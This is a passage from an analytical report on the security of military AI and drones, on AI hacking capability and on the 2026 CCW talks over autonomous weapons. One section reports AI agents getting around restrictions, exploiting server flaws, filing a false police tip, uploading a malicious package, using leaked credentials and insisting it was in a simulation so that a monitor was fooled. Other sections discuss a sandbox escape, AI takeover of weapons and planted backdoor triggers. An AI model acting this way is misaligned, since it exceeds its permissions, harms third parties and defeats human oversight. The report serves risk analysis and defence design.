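With separate drones, the army loses a few nearly every time, and the chance of losing more than 20 is under 0.2%, so it can plan for its losses. With the shared server, it will usually lose none, so commanders may think the arrangement is safe until the whole fleet fails or an enemy takes control of it.

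Dividing the drones among ten servers keeps an intruder from taking all of them at once, but only if the same flaw or password doesn't work on every server. A single shared server is easier to protect, because specialists can guard it better than crews can guard 1,000 drones, and they can use it to repair a flaw in every drone within an hour. If good security cut the chance of a takeover to 0.1%, the average loss would fall to one drone. The army would then lose fewer drones on average, but it could still lose all 1,000 at once, which would be very unlikely if each drone were controlled separately.

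Sending each update to a few drones first would expose faults that appear immediately, but not planted behavior triggered by a certain date or a painted symbol.

### How well AI can hack

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and at first gave it only to selected organisations so they could secure their software. The model found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser, according to CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*.

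Finding a flaw and turning it into a working attack are separate skills, and Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reaches different conclusions about them. Epoch, a research group that tracks AI progress, combined about 15 tests, most of which measure the ability to build attacks. Mythos Preview's combined score was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a plausible range of three to 13 months.

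It is less clear how much AI helps find flaws. The number of serious flaws recorded at 21 organisations in May was 262% above the 2025 average, but Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in free use of its models, so more searching may explain much of the rise. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl, heavily checked software that moves data across the internet, and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that the model was better than earlier tools.

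AISI tests models on multi-step attacks against simulated networks. Its report *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a significant improvement. Mythos Preview completed the attack on a network called Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts, and no other model completed it. But Quinn reported on the technology news site DIGIT that AISI could not determine whether Mythos Preview could attack well-defended systems.

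Attackers can't count on using Anthropic's best models, but anyone can download an open-weight model and remove its safeguards. In July AISI estimated that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed models in hacking, down from the six to ten months it had measured before. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found a similar gap for a newer Chinese model, GLM-5.3.

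### What this means for old military software

A six-month lag is short for an army. A weapon can serve for 30 years, and if its next software update is two years away, attackers will probably have freely available tools by then that are better than anything Anthropic had in April 2026.

Publishing a security fix can also help attackers, because it shows them where the flaw is. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, gave the AI model GLM-5.3 security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet sent to users of its Firefox browser. The model built working attacks on six versions of the browser for about $1,000 each. This was a controlled test on a browser rather than a weapon, but military networks also run a lot of commercial software. If a unit installs fixes every six months, flaws stay open for an average of three months after their fixes come out. At Lee's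 price, an intelligence service could try to exploit 1,000 fixes for about $1 million.

The curl result suggests that an AI will find few flaws in software that people have checked for years. Few outsiders have checked military software, and the GAO audit showed that even known flaws can go unrepaired. Secrecy gives some protection, since an attacker needs a copy of the software or a way to reach it, but in a war attackers can get copies from captured drones and tablets.

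Defenders can run the same models. The security company Palo Alto Networks said that frontier models had matched a year of penetration testing in under three weeks, according to Epoch AI. Hugging Face used an open-weight model to help defend itself during a breach, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. An army that scans its code and installs repairs within days could end up more secure than before. If the repairs take a year, it will know about the flaws but remain vulnerable to them in the meantime.

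### Agents that work around restrictions

AI agents have also gained access to systems that nobody meant them to enter. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes cases on real websites, some of them belonging to American federal, state and local agencies. Claude used a basic flaw to run commands on a server, obtained data that required a fee or access code, used link-shortening services to get around limits on its browsing tool, and submitted sensitive forms when it should not have.

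In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5, an older and smaller model, was assigned to invent and perform example tasks on random web pages. On 18 July it filled in a form on a Philadelphia police site, indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder. The site marked the tip as spam, and the police learned of it only when Anthropic told them in October, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Anthropic calls most of these cases "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it can't finish a task.

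None of these agents controlled a weapon, and Anthropic judged the real-world effects minimal. The cases are evidence about agents in general. A military AI assistant told to find pictures of a bridge might treat another unit's access limits as an obstacle to get around.

Anthropic considers an earlier set of incidents much more serious. Four Claude models broke into real systems during hacking exercises because a testing partner had mistakenly left the exercises connected to the internet. In one exercise, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public store of Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used login details leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database. It kept writing that it was in a simulation, despite strong evidence that it was not. When Anthropic recreated the situation, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action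 about 80% of the time, and two newer models about 30%.

These agents had orders to attack, and they ran without the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its public models. But armies also give agents orders to attack, and they hold exercises on the equipment they use in war. An agent that too readily concludes "this is only an exercise" would be dangerous there. A second AI that reads the agent's reasoning might not catch the mistake, because one of Anthropic's monitors accepted Mythos 5's claim about the simulation and would have missed the incident.

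### Could someone take over an army's weapons?

If an intruder, a disloyal officer or an AI system tried to seize and use a large armed force, soldiers might refuse the orders, but weapons that follow their software would not. The attacker would need access to the control network, commands the weapons accept, weapons ready for use, fuel, maintenance, and enough time before anyone intervenes.

Intruders have broken into protected networks many times, as in the SolarWinds attack, and GAO's testers got into weapon systems within hours. In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that its AI models had used a previously unknown flaw to escape an isolated test and break into Hugging Face (Fortune, 2026).

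The Viasat attack is a partial precedent for an intruder controlling drones with valid commands. The attackers sent ordinary management commands, and tens of thousands of modems carried them out. No public case involves orders to fire, which may need separate keys. But an intruder may not need to command a drone, because a false marker on a shared map could lead a crew to attack a friendly position under a valid order.

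The attempt would probably fail at the third step for most drones. An FPV drone in a crate has no battery or warhead until a crew fits them. Weapons on alert, such as air-defence batteries and drones in automatic launch boxes, are more exposed. The Patriot that shot down an American pilot in 2003 was reportedly in automatic mode, so it needed only an order to ready the launchers in order to fire.

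Even a successful launch would not give the attacker a lasting force. If a small drone flies for 20 minutes on a battery, 1,000 of them launched together will all be on the ground within half an hour. People would then have to recharge, reload and repair any that survived. Robots could eventually do this work, which would remove one of the best barriers to a takeover.

People could also interrupt the attack by switching off servers, removing batteries, jamming links or shooting drones down. SpaceX, for example, cut off Russia's Starlink terminals within days of deciding to act. Autonomy makes such attacks harder to interrupt, because nobody can recall or jam a drone that needs no link.

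An attacker with an even chance at each of the five steps would complete the whole plan about 3% of the time if the steps were independent. They are not, because a group of officers could supply access, valid orders and loaded weapons together. This makes a coup with inside help much more plausible than a takeover by an AI acting alone. A single surprise strike with weapons already on alert is also more plausible than lasting control of an army.

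It is even easier to stop an army from using its own weapons. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* that people can lose control through disruption alone, without an AI or anyone else gaining it. In their account, control requires sensing, deciding and acting, so disrupting any one of these is enough. An attacker who disables the drones on the morning of an invasion needs only the first two steps of the takeover, and the Viasat attack came close to that.

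### Signed orders and separate networks

Several defences work against both AI and human attackers. The simplest is to make a weapon reject any order it can't authenticate. The sender's equipment uses a secret key to compute a code from the order, and the weapon checks the code before it acts. Each message also includes a number that changes every time, so the weapon can reject a genuine order that an enemy has recorded and sent again.

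Authentication fails if someone steals the key or deceives the person who holds it. An army can require two keys, held by different people in different places, for its most dangerous orders. If each key has a 1% chance of being stolen and the thefts are independent, the chance of losing both is one in 10,000. If both keys are stored on the same server, that chance may be close to 1% again.

Armies can also separate the equipment that fires weapons from the equipment that reads e-mail, shows maps or runs an AI assistant. The assistant could then propose a target but couldn't send the order to fire, whatever text it had read. Sahoo similarly wants software outside the agent to restrict the agent's tools, so the agent can't reason its way past the limit. Sahoo also wants agents to record the source of each belief. If an enemy falsified one sensor's readings, the commander could then delete only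 the beliefs based on them.

### The hacked helicopter

The best public evidence for separation comes from High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS), a programme run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Researchers developed their methods on a small quadcopter, and Boeing engineers then applied them to the Unmanned Little Bird, a full-sized helicopter that can fly with or without a pilot. According to DARPA, a team of professional hackers could take over the aircraft's systems remotely when the programme began.

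The engineers rebuilt the software around seL4, a kernel, or core program that controls what every other program on a computer may do. seL4's developers had written a computer-checked mathematical proof that its code meets its specification. The kernel kept risky software in a sealed compartment. The team gave the hackers their own compartment on the quadcopter to attack from, according to Trustworthy Systems' *SMACCM*.

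At the end of the programme, the hackers attacked the helicopter in flight with two test pilots aboard. They used malicious software in a camera and a virus that had reached the aircraft on a maintenance worker's USB stick. They got into some subsystems, but the helicopter kept flying safely, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Cyber-defense software in the real world* (2019). Years later, DARPA invited hackers at the DEF CON conference to break into the quadcopter, and none succeeded, according to Air Force Magazine's *DARPA Drone Cybersecurity Software Foils Hackers in Demo*.

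The helicopter result is impressive because the hackers started with access inside the aircraft, an advantage a real intruder might not have. The conference result is weaker evidence because volunteers attacked the system for only a few days, while an intelligence service could spend years on it. Both tests also took place before models like Mythos existed, although if a proof correctly rules out a flaw, an AI can't exploit it either.

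### What a proof covers

Proving that software is free of certain flaws has long taken too much work for most software. Verifying the seL4 operating-system kernel took about 20 person-years. AI that writes proofs could greatly reduce this work, and a proof-checking program would still check each step, so users wouldn't have to trust the AI. This could help an army with old software more than any other use of AI, because a proof rules out a whole class of flaws at once instead of one flaw at a time.

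Each proof covers only the property it states. For example, a proof that a program can't crash with a memory error on inputs up to a set size doesn't cover larger inputs or other kinds of error. Darren Cofer, an engineer on HACMS, said that even with a verified kernel, developers must also examine the control and communications software running on top of it, according to Galois' *DARPA Program Makes Progress With Aircraft Cyber Security Research*.

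A proof also holds only if the chip works as its maker describes and people wrote down the right requirement. It doesn't protect against a stolen key, a jammed link or a bribed officer. No one can yet prove that a recogniser will never label a bus as a troop carrier, because no one can define every picture of a bus mathematically. Engineers can prove narrower but useful properties, such as that the drone will not arm outside a given area, whatever the recogniser reports. Even that limit can fail if an enemy spoofs the drone's position.

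### Losing the link and switching off

Designers have to decide what a drone does when its link fails. A reconnaissance drone can fly home or land. An attack drone that hasn't locked on to a target can return, or disable its warhead and come down in an empty place. An enemy that learns these rules may exploit them, for example by jamming a drone so that it lands where soldiers can collect it. If an attack drone always aborts when it loses its link, an enemy can easily defeat it by jamming. The safest rule for civilians therefore makes the drone less effective, and an army should accept a greater loss of effectiveness near a town than over open sea.

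Manual shutdown works best before launch, when a soldier can remove a battery or open a switch that no software can close. Once the drones are in the air, operators need a stop command, which an intruder can misuse. If one stop command works on all 1,000 drones and has a 1% chance of theft, then, like the shared server, it exposes the whole fleet to a single theft, although grounding the drones would do less harm than turning them against the army. Separate commands for each unit would limit the loss but take longer to use in an emergency.

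Shutting down a weapon can also kill people. A drone that stops its motors over a street falls on it, and an air-defence battery that is shut down during a raid lets missiles through. Operators need to be able to land a drone safely as well as stop it immediately, and they need a second air-defence battery running separate software before they switch off the first. They also have to practise shutdowns, since crews who fear being blamed for a false alarm may wait too long.

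### Evidence that would settle it

An army could have skilled testers attack copies of the same command network while defenders protect it, with each side using AI tools in some runs and not in others. The testers would record how long each team took to get in, how many weapons it could command and when the defenders noticed. If attackers using AI succeeded in eight of ten runs against defenders without AI but only two of ten against defenders with it, the difference would probably not be due to chance. The trial should include an old weapon on its usual repair schedule, because testing only a new prototype would make the defenders look better than they are.

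A separate test would measure whether inspectors can find a planted response. They would examine 40 recognisers without knowing which 20 had been tampered with. If they caught only ten and wrongly flagged several others, no army should rely on inspection to clear a model from an untrusted source.

To test the takeover scenario, testers would start with access to a senior officer's account and try to launch unarmed drones from an ordinary base. If the crews who fit the batteries and warheads always stopped them, money would be better spent on protecting weapons already on alert. If the testers could launch drones from automatic boxes without anyone noticing, the army should put a person with a physical switch back at those boxes before buying more.

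## Can states agree on limits and check them?

States have agreed to spend 2027 and 2028 drafting an international instrument on autonomous weapons, but they have not agreed on whether it will be legally binding. Compliance with even a binding treaty would be hard to check, because a drone that searches for its own targets can look exactly like one that follows a target a pilot has marked. The bans on landmines and cluster munitions changed how many armies behaved, even though the bans had no inspectors and the main military powers did not join. But support for them has weakened in Europe since Russia invaded Ukraine.

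### From 2013 to the September text

The talks take place under the CCW, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties and separate protocols on particular weapons, such as mines and blinding lasers. The parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal. The December 2025 draft by the GGE on LAWS, the CCW's expert group, included the warning that "nothing has reached consensus until everything has reached consensus". A government can therefore hold up paragraphs that everyone supports until it gets the changes it wants in others.

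The parties first took up autonomous weapons in 2013. They held three informal meetings of experts from 2014 to 2016 and then set up the expert group, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. In 2019 they endorsed eleven guiding principles, which affirm that IHL applies to autonomous weapons, that people remain responsible for using them, and that states should review new weapons. The principles are not binding and define neither an autonomous weapon nor human control, so no army had to change anything to comply.

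From 2024 the group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, circulated a draft known as the rolling text and revised it between sessions. In September 2025 Brazil said on behalf of 42 countries that the draft was a sufficient basis for negotiations. A year later more than 70 countries took that view, according to *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) by Automated Decision Research, the monitoring team of Stop Killer Robots.

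On 4 September 2026, the group adopted its final report, which included the shared description of lethal autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) called the report "significantly watered down" but noted that it did not rule out further action in November.

Russia, meanwhile, was able to slow the talks through procedure alone. In 2024 it refused to confirm the rules for the CCW's annual meeting unless the other parties restricted observers, so delegates met informally, according to Varella (2024) in *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society*. The 2025 meeting had no general debate and lasted 31 minutes, Reaching Critical Will reported.

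### The conference of November 2026

The CCW's Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on Monday 16 November. Governments arrived with very different plans, which The Straits Times' *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons* (2026) and Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), a summary of the Guardian's reporting, describe:

| Who | Plan |
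|---|---|
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | Negotiate a binding treaty within one year |
| The conference's Swiss chair, Julien Thöni | Negotiate a binding protocol within two years |
| Britain, France and Germany | Negotiate an instrument and leave open whether it binds |
| United States | Talk for five years about a non-binding agreement |
| Russia | No public plan, but a record of resisting binding rules |

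On the first day of the talks, Russia blocked the agenda in a dispute over the rights of observers (Arete News, *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty*, 2026). A Western diplomat had told Reuters beforehand that Russia planned to stop the European Union, an observer, from speaking.

The chair's plan for a binding protocol by 2028 still won the backing of a clear majority. By the middle of the week, Stop Killer Robots had counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to one (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). That count may overstate firm support, since "open to" is a broad category. Even 127 supporters would not have been enough, because the consensus rule lets a single state block a decision.

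*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the most detailed account of what followed, though Løvold plainly sympathises with the treaty's supporters. By Thursday evening, all the operative parts of the proposal were in square brackets, which mark disputed wording. Someone had proposed replacing "negotiate" with "consider and formulate", and "protocol" with "instrument or instruments". According to another, heavily qualified sentence, the new text would mainly clarify or codify existing law and add new rules only "where necessary".

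On Friday afternoon a new draft proposed negotiations on a "framework protocol". Hardly anyone seemed to know what that meant, since the CCW is already a framework with protocols attached. The conference ran past its deadline, and the majority kept making concessions through the night. The proposal changed from a framework protocol to a protocol, then to an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions "with the presumption of a protocol", and then to the same instrument without that presumption.

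At about 2 a.m. the draft proposed to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". It no longer promised a treaty, but Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By 3.30 a.m. the draft used "elaborate" instead of "negotiate" and no longer mentioned prohibitions or restrictions. The conference ended just before 5 a.m. on Saturday 21 November.

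The head of the Russian delegation reportedly said that Moscow had not instructed him to accept negotiations of any kind. Some delegates suspected that this lack of instructions was a tactic. Russia also repeated its argument from existing law, according to Jurist. Løvold blames both Russia and the United States, but in this account only Russia still objected to the final wording, and it is unclear whether the United States would have accepted the two o'clock draft.

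### What the new mandate is worth

Under the final document, the expert group is to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" during 2027 and 2028. The group will also recommend whether the instrument should be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework, and the parties will decide later.

In a statement reprinted in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026), Switzerland's foreign ministry called the outcome "a significant step forward in the field of humanitarian disarmament" and argued that the consensus rule had put an immediate treaty mandate out of reach. The ICRC (2026) regretted that the conference had not agreed on "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate" for a binding instrument. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that works on risks from AI, called the result "an empty agreement". Nicole van Rooijen, who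 runs Stop Killer Robots, said the delay puts civilians at risk because armies are already using the technology.

Comparing the new mandate with the old ones helps to judge who is right. The UN (2022) and the UN (2025) reprinted the two before it:

| Decided in | What the experts had to do |
|---|---|
| 2013 | "discuss the questions related to emerging technologies" |
| 2021 | "consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" |
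| 2023 | "further consider and formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument" |
| 2026 | "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

The group's mandate already used the word "elaborate" in 2021, but what the group has to produce has changed from measures to parts of an instrument, and now to the instrument itself. This is progress, as Switzerland says, although it took 13 years. But as critics point out, each of the last three mandates includes the words "by consensus". Supporters of a treaty kept their 2028 deadline but lost the commitment that made it worth having, and any one government will again be able to block a binding text in 2028.

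### Votes in New York

The UN General Assembly decides by vote, so no single government can block it. In November 2023, its disarmament committee adopted the first resolution on autonomous weapons, which stressed an "urgent need" for the world to address them, Atlas of Wars reported. The committee has passed one every year since. The resolutions received 164 votes in 2023, 161 in 2024 and 156 in 2025. Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* reports 163 votes in October 2026. Russia voted against the resolutions from the start. The United States supported them in 2023 and 2024 but voted against the one in 2025.

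These majorities are large partly because the resolutions commit states to little. The first requested a report from the Secretary-General, and the second set up two days of informal talks in New York. The 2025 text only encouraged states to "conduct further exchanges", which Stop Killer Robots called extremely disappointing. Fewer states support stronger measures. While 163 states voted for the latest resolution, 98 were at least open to a binding instrument, and about a dozen wanted to finish one within a year.

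The Assembly could do more by bringing a treaty to a vote, although a vote can't make a government sign. In 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on a treaty regulating the arms trade, so its supporters took the text to the Assembly, which adopted it by 154 votes to three. In 2017 a conference convened by the Assembly adopted a treaty banning nuclear weapons with 122 votes, but no nuclear-armed state has joined.

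### Voluntary commitments

Governments that dislike treaties have offered declarations instead. In February 2023 the United States launched a Political Declaration on the responsible military use of AI and autonomy, which more than 50 governments have endorsed. They have agreed to give military AI well-defined uses, test it throughout its life, train the people who use it, and be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. Russia and China have not endorsed it. The declaration is not binding and has no procedure for checking compliance, so it mainly shows what the endorsing governments consider good practice.

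The Netherlands and South Korea started a parallel series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). The summits produce voluntary documents, but the largest military powers have become less willing to support them. About 60 countries, including the United States and China, backed a general call to action in The Hague in 2023. A similar number backed a more detailed "blueprint" in Seoul in 2024, but China did not. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the final document, and neither the United States nor China did.

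### Leaving the CCW

Supporters of a treaty could also negotiate without the governments that oppose one, as happened with landmines and cluster munitions. In May 1996 CCW members tightened the convention's rules on landmines but did not ban them. That October Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited every willing government to return to Ottawa within 14 months to sign a ban, and 122 states did so in December 1997. In 2006 CCW members could not agree to negotiate on cluster munitions, which scatter bomblets over a wide area. Norway then started a separate process, and 94 states signed a ban in 2008.

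Neither process gave any state a veto. Governments that opposed a ban could stay away, and those that took part had already broadly accepted its purpose. The Guardian noted that the CCW, by contrast, has produced no new law regulating weapons in 30 years. Its 2003 protocol deals with clearing unexploded munitions after a war.

Løvold thinks that states which want rules must now look outside the CCW. Russia, the United States and Israel would almost certainly stay out of a separate treaty, and Britain, France and Germany might too. Waiting until 2028 would leave time to try both routes, but companies would sell weapons for two more years before any ban. A sensible compromise would be to prepare a separate treaty while the CCW talks continue, because the threat of one gives Russia and the United States a reason to make concessions in Geneva.

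### Why checking is difficult

Arms-control inspectors usually count or measure objects. A 1987 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked identical from the outside. Inspectors could tell them apart by measuring neutrons from the warheads, because the two missiles carried their warheads in different configurations. Fujimoto and Benz use this case to show that AI lacks a physical measurement that experts on both sides will accept.

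The only difference between a drone that follows a marked truck and one that searches for trucks may be one file, or a single setting in that file. An inspector who looks only at the hardware could not tell whether a person or the software chooses the target.

Inspecting drones' software would help only until someone changed it. Suppose an army has put forbidden search software on 100 of its 10,000 drones. Inspectors who examine 300 drones at random have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the 100. But if all the drones take updates from a shared server, the army could load the forbidden software onto the whole fleet within an hour of the inspectors leaving. By contrast, an army that has destroyed its missiles needs months or years to replace them, which gives the other side some warning.

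Inspection would also reveal secrets. With a copy of the recogniser, an enemy could test decoys and camouflage until some worked, and access to the update system would show it where to attack the network. An army at war will not give foreign inspectors access to either.

Nuclear inspectors have worked on a similar problem, since no country will show others how its warheads are built. In 2009 Britain and Norway rehearsed inspecting the dismantling of a warhead, with Norway playing the nuclear power. They developed an "information barrier", a device that measures a sealed container and shows only whether the result matches what the owner declared. A comparable device could play agreed video to a drone's computer and report only whether the software ordered an attack on an object that nobody had marked.

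Such a test would catch careless cheating but miss software whose search mode stays off until it receives a code, for the same reason that ordinary tests miss a hidden response planted in training data. The inspectors would also have to come back after every update.

### What armies could still check

In 2013 the physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed that armies keep the video and commands from each engagement in a file and compute its hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. The army would send only the hash to an international body. If someone later alleged an illegal attack, the army could show investigators the file, and they could use the hash to confirm that nobody had edited it since.

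Logging suits drones with terminal guidance even though the drone destroys itself, because the pilot marks the target while the link still works and the ground station can record the choice. A strike with no matching record would then be suspicious. But an army could record a false choice at the time, or refuse to share its records and accept the suspicion. Logs would be most useful inside an honest army, whose own lawyers and courts could read them.

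National weapons reviews require a government to put its reasons in writing for each new weapon, and a parliament or court may later ask for them. But each government judges its own weapons, and Russia opposes any common procedure. As a smaller step, states could agree to declare which software changes require a new review. A change that lets a drone attack an unmarked object should require one.

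Export controls can stop some complete weapons, since few companies make them and a customs officer can recognise a loitering munition. They work much less well on components. Nvidia modules, which also run farm machines and delivery robots, reached Russia's V2U and Molniya drones despite American sanctions. Complete weapons sometimes get through too, as the Kargu-2 did in Libya despite an arms embargo.

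The most promising limits are on features an inspector can see. A treaty could cap the flight time of small armed drones that search for targets, since a drone with a 20-minute battery can't search for three hours, whatever its software does. It could also require every such drone to carry a receiver for a stop command. Investigators in Zaporizhzhia could see at once that the drones there had no antenna. A cheater could fit a dummy antenna, but finding one in a captured drone would be good evidence of bad faith.

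These limits restrict the time and distance over which a wrong choice of target can do harm, as the ICRC's proposed caps are meant to do, but they don't show who chose the target. Long-range missiles and the drones Ukraine sends against Russian refineries also fly for hours, often without a link, towards targets that people chose. A rule strict enough to cover the V2U could cover them too, unless it applied only to weapons that their owners had declared able to search for targets.

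Fujimoto and Benz suggest that governments may find it easier to begin with measures that build confidence without imposing limits. For example, they could exchange information about their testing methods or invite observers to an exercise. Rivals made such arrangements during the Cold War even when they could not agree to give up weapons.

### Do any of these texts cover hacking?

Two of the international texts briefly address security. Under one of the 2019 guiding principles, states developing or acquiring autonomous weapons should consider safeguards, including "cyber-security against hacking or data spoofing", and the risk that terrorists will acquire the weapons. The American-led Political Declaration calls for testing the "safety, security, and effectiveness" of military AI.

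Neither sentence would have forced anyone to fix the faults described in the US Army's 2025 memo. A government can consider cyber-security and still decide it costs too much. No text sets a standard, requires tests by skilled attackers, or obliges a government to report intrusions. US policy for American weapons is stricter than either international text, since Directive 3000.09 requires realistic tests against enemy interference.

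The gap also matters for human control. If a treaty required that a person be able to supervise a weapon and switch it off, an army could meet the wording of the rule with a stop command that any intruder could block. The drafters could prevent this by requiring that the command work even when an enemy is trying to block it.

States will not publish their weapons' weaknesses, and many want to be able to hack their enemies' weapons. But even rivals have reason to warn each other when they lose control of a weapon. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unauthorised incident that might lead to the detonation of a nuclear weapon. A similar promise to report hijacked drones would need no inspection, and it could stop one side from retaliating for an attack that the other never ordered.

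### Would a treaty without the main powers change anything?

The United States, Russia, China and India never joined the ban on anti-personnel mines, but its members have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines. More than 50 countries once made these mines, and about a dozen now do or reserve the right to. Researchers recorded more than 9,000 people killed or injured by mines and other explosive remnants in 1999, about 3,500 in 2013 and more than 6,000 in 2024. These changes can't all be attributed to the treaty. Casualties fell partly because some wars ended and donors paid for clearance, and much of the later rise came from improvised mines and from wars in countries such as Syria and Myanmar.

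The bans also influenced some who never signed. The United States stopped exporting anti-personnel mines in 1992, before the ban, and hardly used them for three decades. Textron, the last American maker of cluster munitions, stopped making them in 2016, although American law still allowed it.

The war in Ukraine has weakened the bans on cluster munitions and anti-personnel mines. Russia has used both weapons extensively, and the United States sent Ukraine cluster munitions in 2023 and anti-personnel mines in 2024. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland have since left the mine treaty because they fear a Russian attack, and Lithuania has also left the cluster munitions treaty. Ukraine declared its own membership of the mine treaty suspended in 2025. A ban seems to hold best where governments do not expect to need the weapon.

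Neither treaty has inspectors who routinely visit arsenals. Members report on their own stockpiles, and campaigners and journalists investigate reports of use. They can do this because mines and unexploded bomblets stay in the ground and can be identified. Victims of a drone usually can't tell whether a pilot or the software chose them, and the case in Zaporizhzhia depended on several recovered drones and an unencrypted memory. Public shame, which did much to enforce the earlier bans, would therefore be less effective here. States may also break a ban when breaches are hard to see. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 ban on biological weapons and then ran a huge secret programme for years.

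A government that left a treaty on autonomous weapons could also rearm faster than one that left the mine ban. Poland has to build or buy the mines it gave up. A country with a million camera-guided drones could turn many of them into autonomous weapons with a software update, if its engineers had already prepared one. Treaty members would be tempted to prepare one as insurance.

A treaty without the main powers would probably stop companies in member states from selling finished weapons that target people, and it would make banks and allied armies wary of such weapons. That could keep them out of some civil wars. The treaty would do little to restrain Russia or Ukraine in the present war, and members that feared an invasion might leave. A narrower ban has a better chance of working because armies give up a weapon more easily when they have another way to do the same job. A ban on weapons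 that target people meets that condition better than limits on weapons that attack trucks far behind the front.

### Evidence that would settle it

The 2027 drafts will show whether the main powers are willing to accept limits. Consensus can still produce something if Russia and the United States accept even one duty they do not already recognise, such as a cap on how long a weapon may search. If they agree only to restate existing law, there is no point in waiting for 2028.

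Two friendly governments could test inspection without a treaty. One would secretly put search software on some of its drones, and the other would try to find those drones using only a device that gives yes-or-no answers. They would repeat the exercise after a software update, and a separate team would try to build decoys from what the inspectors had learned. If the inspectors found most of the altered drones and the decoys failed, armies would lose their best argument against inspection. If the inspectors succeeded only when they could read the code, a treaty would have to rely on physical limits and the examination of wreckage.

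If some states adopt a ban, researchers could use weapons sales to check whether it also influences states that don't join. They could list every weapon that makers advertise as able to select human targets, note which countries buy them, and repeat the survey after five years. A fall in sales to non-members as well as members would suggest that the ban had influenced both. If sales merely moved to makers in non-member countries, the ban would have restrained only its members.
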